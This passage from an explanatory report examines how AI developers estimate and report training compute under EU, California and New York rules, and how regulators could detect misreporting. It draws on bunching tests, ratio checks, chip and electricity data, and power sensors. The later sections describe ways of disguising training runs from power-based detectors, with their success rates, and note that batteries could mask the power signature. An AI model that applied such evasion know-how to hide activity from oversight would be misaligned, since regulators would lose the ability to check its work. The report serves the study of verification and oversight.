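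The two methods should agree, but only with the right inputs. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for others to try both. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, and that speed doubles when the chip uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

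| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × 37 billion active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × all 671 billion parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip hours at 16-bit peak speed, 50% utilization | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip hours at 8-bit peak speed, 50% utilization | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first result is the best of the four. The second is wrong because most of the parameters are unused for any given token. The last two are too high because V3's utilization was lower than 50%. To match the first result, utilization would have to be about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. The EU's main compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the choice of method could put the same model at a third of the threshold, just below it, or at six times it.

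Utilization can be measured with or without the calculations that chips often repeat to save memory. This repetition can raise the work per parameter and token from six operations to eight, so an engineer who includes it could get a figure a third higher than one who doesn't, though both would be describing the same run accurately. The Commission lets developers leave the repeated work out.

The first formula also leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. According to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites, this computation equals all the rest once the text's length in tokens is 12 times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token). For a model with a width of 8,192, that is about 98,000 tokens. The Commission's footnote on when the formula is safe to use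 compares text length with the parameter count instead of the width. Practically any language model would pass that test, so a developer could follow the guidelines and still report too little compute.

### What counts as training

A developer may pre-train a model on a huge body of text, fine-tune it several times, feed it text written by another model, and abandon a dozen experiments along the way. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its examples are more specific:

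| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs taught this one (distillation) | No |
| Training reward models, which score outputs during training | No |
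| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

It is sometimes unclear whether compute used to generate data counts as training compute. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, but if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the results, its compute doesn't count. A developer who generates ten batches and keeps one could describe the other nine as either rejected samples or failed experiments.

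The exemptions also create opportunities for gaming. A developer could publish a synthetic dataset and stop counting the compute that produced it. It could also train a very large model, use it only in-house, and sell a smaller model distilled from it. However, the Commission would consider the large model to be on the market if the developer used it in internal processes that are essential to a product. It is debatable whether distilling the smaller model counts as such a process.

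The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the model's total. An outside company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model is in the EU's highest-risk class, the limit is a third of 10²⁵. Such a company benefits when the original developer reports a large number, because a third of 6 × 10²⁵ is six times as high a limit as a third of 10²⁵.

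Under the guidelines, one model can have two correct totals. Only compute that directly updates the parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The wider list applies to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

### What the law requires developers to report

The EU is the only one of the three jurisdictions below that requires a compute figure.

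| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Compute figure | Required above the threshold | Not required | Not required |
| Who receives it | European Commission | Nobody | Nobody |
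| Published | No | No | No |
| Who can check | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney General, as enforcer | Attorney General, as enforcer |

**European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate.

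With that margin, a reported 9.9 × 10²⁴ is consistent with a true total of almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. Deliberately choosing the low end would breach the best-judgement requirement, but an outsider would struggle to prove it. A developer whose estimate is below 10²⁵ also does not have to submit a notification. It must normally still keep technical documentation, including the compute used and energy consumed, and give it to the AI Office on request. (Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.) If the developer doesn't know the energy figure, the act lets it estimate one from the compute, in which case neither figure can be used to check the other.

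The Commission keeps the information it receives confidential to protect trade secrets. It can demand more information, evaluate models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amending law of 2026 postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, but according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it did not roll back any rules already in force.

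Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has limited capacity to check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. An evaluation could also miss a false compute figure, because someone with full access to a model can count its parameters but cannot easily tell how many tokens its developer trained it on.

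Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes a November open letter to EU leaders that makes a similar complaint. In it, The Future Society and other groups wrote that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary but not enough, because developers still partly set the criteria by which the Office judges them. For compute, this applies to the estimation method, though the Commission has said what to include.

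The Commission may change the threshold. In February, it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

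California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in the AGORA document archive). The law doesn't mention synthetic data or discarded experiments, so a developer could calculate different totals under California and EU rules.

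Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It covers the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to state training compute, even though a compute threshold determines who has to publish one. Developers can also redact trade secrets. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a wrong compute figure would not usually count as one.

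California's legislature seems to have noticed the problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, and it must consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, does not require transparency reports to include compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the seven basic items they must include, which are the same as California's. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act close to California's law and capped penalties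 at $1 million per violation.

Large developers must also file a statement with a state office every two years, or pay $1,000 a day. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* says this statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, so it won't include compute figures either. A federal bill drafted in 2026 closely follows the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

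### What outsiders can see

Some developers publish far more than the law requires. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the largest model's parameters (405 billion), training tokens (15.6 trillion) and total compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP). The first formula gives the same total. Meta also published the chip hours, about 31 million, which imply an average utilization of 35%. The paper reported a utilization of 38 to 43% while training was running, and interruptions could account for much of the difference.

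In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its report on the model. Other developers of closed models have often done the same, so the public depends on estimates, mainly from the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch's database has separate fields for the estimation method, the compute used after pre-training, and the hardware utilization, so readers can tell whether a total is based on published parameter and token counts or was inferred indirectly.

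Company-wide figures are sometimes easier to find than figures for a single model. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared that spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs. Companies that can learn from the leaders might be expected to spend less on experiments and a larger share on final runs, but of these two, only MiniMax did. The comparison covers only three companies, too few to establish a reliable ratio for converting a company's total into the compute behind one model.

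The totals are uncertain too. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, but Epoch AI says it has no great estimate of how much compute each of the five developers with the most compute uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic may change by 10 to 25% depending on who is counted as paying for the compute when a cloud company resells a model. It also says cloud partners own virtually all the capacity these two companies use. Those partners presumably have billing records, so they also know roughly how much compute each developer bought.

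### Reasons to report too little or too much

A developer near 10²⁵ FLOP has a clear reason to stay below that threshold in the EU, because above it the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, so these governments at least believe the burden is real.

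The largest companies probably have less reason to understate their compute. Llama 3 was already at almost four times the 10²⁵ threshold in 2024, and Meta would have to understate its successors' compute enormously to get them under it. The 10²⁶ threshold matters more to the largest companies, but SB 53's preamble says the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so they would gain little by avoiding the law. Smaller companies whose models fall near a threshold have the most to gain from understating.

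In the EU, a company can also seek to avoid the duties honestly, by notifying the Commission and arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. The duties apply until the Commission agrees. A company that conceals that its model is above the threshold may still face them, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

Developers can also gain by appearing to spend little on training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, and in January 2025 that figure helped set off a sharp fall in the shares of American chip companies. DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It was truthful for what it covered, but many readers took it for the cost of developing the model. A Chinese company may have a further reason to understate its compute if it has used chips that US export controls were meant to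 keep from it.

With investors, developers usually have an incentive to overstate compute instead. More compute suggests a more capable model and a company that can keep up with competitors, and customers and recruits may draw the same conclusion. Exaggeration is riskier in a share prospectus, where a false figure can bring lawsuits, than in an interview or at a product launch.

A developer can satisfy both investors and regulators without lying. It can tell investors about all the chips it controls and give a regulator the compute of one final run, leaving out everything the rules exempt. The two numbers can differ by a large factor. HFC-22 plant operators had less freedom, because the UN and the buyers of their credits used the same monitoring reports.

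### Compared with 163 plant reports

The HFC-23 analysts had 163 published and verified reports, all using the same crediting method, and could follow each plant over time. No similar dataset exists for training compute. The closest equivalent is developers' notifications to the European Commission, but these are confidential, and each model has only one estimate, made with whichever method its developer chose.

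The number of models is also small. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2026 figure is smaller than the number of plants in the CDM. More models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but the notifications omit models just below that threshold, the ones an analyst looking for manipulation would most want to see.

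The error permitted in compute reports also makes misreporting harder to detect. If the CDM had let operators report waste ratios to within 30%, a plant that reported 3%, a common cut-off, could have had a true ratio anywhere from 2.1% to 3.9%.

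## Applying the HFC-23 tests to compute reports

Each of the four kinds of test that analysts applied to the refrigerant plants has a counterpart for training compute, but most of the data needed is private.

| Test | Evidence from the plants | Data the same test on compute needs | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching | Waste ratios and output beside the limits | Accurate totals for models on both sides of a threshold | Developers, and the European Commission if it asks |
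| Ratio check | HFC-23 divided by HCFC-22 | Parameters, tokens and chip-hours for the same run | Anyone, but only for some open models |
| Changed incentive | The same plant with and without credits | Totals from the same developer before and after a rule changes | Developers; outsiders have rough estimates |
| Outside measurement | HFC-23 in the air | Chip use or electricity for a particular run | Cloud companies and data center operators |

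### Looking for models just below a threshold

A compute threshold is a notch, so if developers avoid the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it, with a gap just above. Nobody appears to have published a test for this pattern, although Epoch AI has a public database of more than 3,700 models.

The first obstacle is the small number of models. Suppose developers ignore the threshold, and a model near it is equally likely to fall on either side. With ten such models, at least eight would fall below the threshold by chance 5.5% of the time, and at least nine would 1.1% of the time. The test therefore needs at least nine below the threshold to meet the usual 5% standard. The next table shows how often the test would detect some developers moving their models from just above the threshold to just below it.

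| Share of models moved | Expected share below the threshold | Chance that at least 9 of 10 are below | Models needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | – |
| One in five | 60% | 5% | About 150 |
| Half | 75% | 24% | About 23 |

The one-in-five assumption is not especially pessimistic, because most of the Pakistani wage earners with a reason to avoid their tax notch did not respond to it.

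In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from 12 developers, fewer than the 17 plants with credits, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Like successive reports from one plant, models from the same company are not independent.

A simple count from this list reveals little about whether developers avoid the threshold. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the same page mentions only one that was probably a similar distance below the threshold, Meta's video generator Movie Gen. Avoidance would produce the opposite pattern, but the list was meant to collect models above the threshold, so it leaves out most of those below. Epoch AI also had 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ but could not confidently rule out. If all 22 were close to the threshold, anywhere from one to 23 of the 29 nearby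 models could be under it. A count as high as 23 would happen by chance about one time in 860.

The estimates are also too rough. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero on a logarithmic scale, a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has about a 46% chance of being estimated above 10²⁵. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵. An analyst relying on that estimate would have wrongly suspected Alibaba of hiding about half the model's compute.

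Sometimes the analyst's own judgement puts a model at the threshold. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10²⁴ using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, for which Inflection had reported that amount. This was reasonable for a database, but it moved one of the few models near the threshold from below it to exactly on it. Rounding could have a similar effect, since the legal limits are powers of ten and a developer that reports only one significant figure may well write 10²⁵.

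The Commission can get more accurate totals from developers, but it would still have to wait for enough models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026. Across those dates, its uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

### Lawful reasons to stay below

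If the Commission did find a clear cluster just below 10²⁵, this would suggest that the threshold influenced developers, but not that they reported false numbers. In the Chinese air-quality data, a sharp edge pointed to misreporting because no mayor could control the weather that precisely. A developer, however, chooses its model's size and the amount of training data in advance. Erben and colleagues think that developers typically know whether a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final run begins, so a company that wants to stay below it can plan a smaller run.

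The company may also have chosen a smaller model for reasons unrelated to the threshold. A smaller model is cheaper to train and run, and the company may not have enough chips for a larger one.

Deliberately staying below a compute threshold is also less obviously harmful than making extra waste to earn credits. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the EU's duties does use less compute, and the rule exempts smaller models because legislators expected them to be less dangerous.

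The harm arises if the developer gets the same capabilities from compute that does not count. Epoch AI notes that pre-training once made up 90 to 99% of training compute, but that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and further training in reasoning, which compute rules often leave out. Models also use compute after training, when they work for longer on a user's question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold rules it reviewed attaches a duty to this later use. A developer might shift compute to these uses for purely technical reasons, and its reported total would be correct whether or not it did so for those reasons.

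### Checking the numbers against each other

For a training run, the closest equivalent of a plant's waste ratio is utilization. If a developer publishes parameters, tokens and chip-hours, anyone can calculate it:

implied utilization = (6 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second)

Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60% for language models. The table applies the formula to three open models, using a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are from 2024. The company Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, in July 2025. It trained the model on 11.2 trillion tokens, using 384 H100 chips for 24 days.

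| Model | Total from parameters and tokens (FLOP) | Implied utilization | Totals that would imply 20 to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 2.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 1.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| SmolLM3 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 26% | 1.6 to 4.7 × 10²³ |

None of these figures looks suspicious, but the last column shows how inaccurate a reported total could be without raising suspicion. Given the chip-hours Meta published for Llama 3.1, a compute total 42% lower or 74% higher than the real one would still have implied a normal utilization. For a model near the EU's limit, an error of that size could decide which rules apply. If a run used 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilization, a report of just under 10²⁵ would imply a utilization of about 20%, which is low but not unheard of.

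A developer's own record would narrow the range, just as a plant's earlier ratios were more useful to analysts than the industry average. If a company's utilization on the same chips usually stays between 30 and 40%, a misstatement of more than about 14% would begin to stand out for a run in the middle of that range. But this comparison requires several similar runs, and companies change their chips and methods every year or two.

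More detail about the run also helps. Erben and colleagues recalculated Llama 3.1's total to include the extra computation that long texts require and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That raises the implied utilization to 37%, close to the 38 to 43% that Meta measured.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require two compute estimates, one from parameters and tokens and one from hardware. They warn that the two can differ by a factor of two even when a developer reports honestly, and suggest treating a gap of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance. Where a regulator knows the chip-hours, a tenfold gap is a very lenient standard. For Llama 3.1, it would mean a utilization of either 3.5%, which would be extremely wasteful, or 350%, which is impossible. A regulator could reasonably question much smaller gaps.

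Some gaps between reported and measured compute have an innocent cause, such as the repeated calculations that the EU lets developers leave out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a company describes as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who saw only the chips' activity would find 50% more compute than the company described and could not immediately tell whether the excess came from repeated calculations or an undeclared run.

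The ratio check also fails if someone changes several numbers together. Halving both the tokens and the chip-hours halves the reported total but leaves the implied utilization the same. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because direct verification would require access to the hardware. The refrigerant plants were better protected against this because outsiders calibrated their HFC-23 meters, whereas no outside body calibrates a count of training tokens.

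The ratio check is most useful against mistakes and careless misreporting. For example, it would quickly catch a developer that counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones, because the implied utilization would be over 600%.

### Before and after a rule changes

Project 1105 was strong evidence because analysts could compare the same reactor with and without credits. Developers do not normally train the same model twice, so the nearest equivalent is a series of models from one company. If each model used several times as much compute as the last, until one used just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the series would resemble the records of projects 193 and 549, whose waste ratios stopped falling just above 3%.

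Such a halt should be easy to notice because compute has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer whose last model used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would pass 10²⁵ in about four months, so a year spent just below that level would stand out. But the developer might also have stopped there because it ran out of money or chips, or found a way to get better results from the same compute.

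The same growth makes a simple comparison of dates unreliable. EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, its duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Developers might have responded to any of these dates. Erben and colleagues say that infrastructure planning begins 3 to 12 months before training, which typically takes another 2 to 6 months. Planning and training together can therefore take up to 18 months, over which fivefold yearly growth would multiply frontier compute by 11. Any effect of the rules would have to be distinguishable from that increase.

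The timing of a single model can wrongly suggest that its developer waited for a reporting rule to end. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and a month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. The availability of chips is enough to explain the date. xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100 chips only in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, and training takes months. xAI would also have had to commit the chips before it knew that the order would be revoked.

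A change in the threshold would be a better test. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's limit to 10²⁶. If the Commission does so, any cluster that developers created by avoiding 10²⁵ should disappear, as the bunching at Pakistan's old tax notches did after the reform. A cluster that remained would probably have a technical or financial cause. Analysts could also look for clusters at levels where no duty begins, such as 2 × 10²⁵, to see how often they arise by chance.

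Comparing the figures that one developer gives to different governments would test the reporting more directly, because the figures would describe the same model. But only the EU now requires a figure, and an honest developer could report different figures where the legal definitions differ.

### Chips, electricity and satellite images

Atmospheric measurements gave a total for HFC-23 emissions that did not depend on operators' reports. The supply of AI chips can provide a similar check, since a developer cannot use more compute than its chips can perform. Epoch AI estimates chip sales and ownership, and uses satellite images and building permits to track the power capacity and construction dates of AI data centers. It also publishes 90% intervals for how much compute leading developers use.

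These figures can set an upper limit that is informative for a small company. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At 35% utilization, that cluster would need more than five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If outsiders were confident that a company had no other chips, they could rule out a secret run of several times 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the largest developers, the limit is far too high to be useful. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 35% utilization, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than 12 hours and 10²⁶ in about five days. Satellite images can show that the building exists, but not what its chips computed at a given time.

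Uncertainty about the chips is also far larger than the compute used by a run near the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of about 2 to 3 million H100s out of some 20 million. The extra million H100s at the top of that range, running for a month at 35% utilization, would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train 90 models at the EU's threshold. Epoch AI says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* that developers rarely disclose their exact chips and that many of its estimates are "substantially uncertain", especially for Meta and Google DeepMind.

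Electricity gives a third estimate of a run's size, alongside parameters and hardware. An analyst divides the energy used by the power per chip to get chip-hours, then multiplies by peak speed and utilization. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which servers with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, 18% less than the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. At that power, Llama 3.1's 31 million chip-hours would use about 33 gigawatt-hours. An analyst who knew the energy exactly but used the rated power would get only 25 million chip-hours. This error is smaller than the uncertainty about utilization, but average power also varies with the work, and a whole building's meter includes cooling and other customers' jobs.

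Cloud records would be more precise, because providers already measure chip use for billing. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare these records with what developers report. A cloud company could say how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them, a sign of a large training run. The records would still give only an upper limit on training compute, since a customer may use the same chips for research or for serving users. They would also be less independent when the developer and the cloud company are part of the same group, as at Google. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help or the developer's consent to get the records.

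Compute accounting is a more ambitious approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes an operator that declares everything its chips did and lets inspectors re-run part of it. The inspectors subtract the verified work from what the chips could have done. If too little is left for a forbidden run, the operator has shown that none took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for their work. A developer could combine these receipts to prove that it had trained no model above a given threshold.

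Any error in the larger figures carries over into the remainder, as with the disputed 3.7% waste ratio for plants outside the CDM. If inspectors can account for a large data center's work to within 5%, their error over a month could be as large as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a site the size of New Carlisle running at 35% utilization, about three times the EU threshold.

### Sensors that can recognize training

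Several research groups have tried to detect training directly, by its effect on a chip's power use. Their work mainly concerns future agreements that would let an inspector install equipment, which no current compute law requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes two problems for such an inspector. A company might make a false declaration, or it might honestly declare something the rules forbid. A company that games the rules makes a true declaration of an allowed activity, so even perfect sensors would not expose the gaming.

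*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recordings from a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The recordings cover 17 AI models, each running in normal use and in three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads. A program trained on such data distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families that were not in its training data. One kind of disguise reduced its detection rate to between 48 and 88%, but a second test raised the rate to at least 98%.

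Data from the chips' own sensors work about as well when nobody is cheating. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. But among disguises the detection program had not learned to recognize, it detected only 43% of cases using the hardest one. The data also come from hardware that the operator controls.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. Instead of teaching a program what training looks like, Kimpson recorded the electric current of an H200 while it did permitted work, and had the program flag anything different. It works in these steps:

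1. The operator declares what the chip will do, such as answering users' requests or standing idle.
2. The inspector records the current during that work, as a reference.
3. A program compares each later five-second stretch with the reference.
4. If at least three of five consecutive stretches look unfamiliar, it raises an alarm.

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work in a day's recording, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, these results come from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat this detector.

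The main weakness is the reference recording. If the inspector leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then raise no alarms about later training. The CDM's limits had a similar weakness, since they relied on plants' own records from the years before the scheme.

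*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied a single power meter for a whole facility, because a sensor on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This gives the building's power use a regular pulse, which is absent when the chips are serving users. The paper's detection program follows the pulse even when its speed drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate, and needed only two meter readings a second.

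The most effective of eight strategies for disguising training hid it in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, an operator using that strategy needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Falsifying a written report takes no extra compute, so a meter that forces a cheating operator to double its compute would make cheating significantly harder.

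However, all the power data in this study came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method at a real data center. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false detection. Enough batteries between the chips and the meter would remove the rhythm from its readings.

None of these four experiments measured how many operations a training run used. A sensor could show that chips were training for 60 days when the developer had declared 30, which would expose a large misstatement of chip-hours or an undeclared run. The inspector would still need to know the chips' utilization to turn 60 days into a FLOP total. Sensors could therefore correct the ratio check's worst weakness, its complete dependence on the developer's figures, but they would not reduce its margin of error.

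### No documented case so far

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI developer falsifying its training compute figures to avoid a legal duty, and no one has shown that a developer deliberately kept a model just below a threshold. In 2025, Erben and colleagues described both under-reporting and undeclared runs as "theoretical" challenges for verification.

This is weak evidence that developers report honestly, because hardly anyone has been able to check. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU threshold assumes someone can reliably measure or report training compute, and that nobody has verified this.

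The first evidence of any misreporting may well come from an employee. Engineers and finance staff know how many chips a run used and for how long, so they could recognize a false total without a statistical test. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblower protections already cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. Staff at cloud companies could come forward, as could staff at developers.
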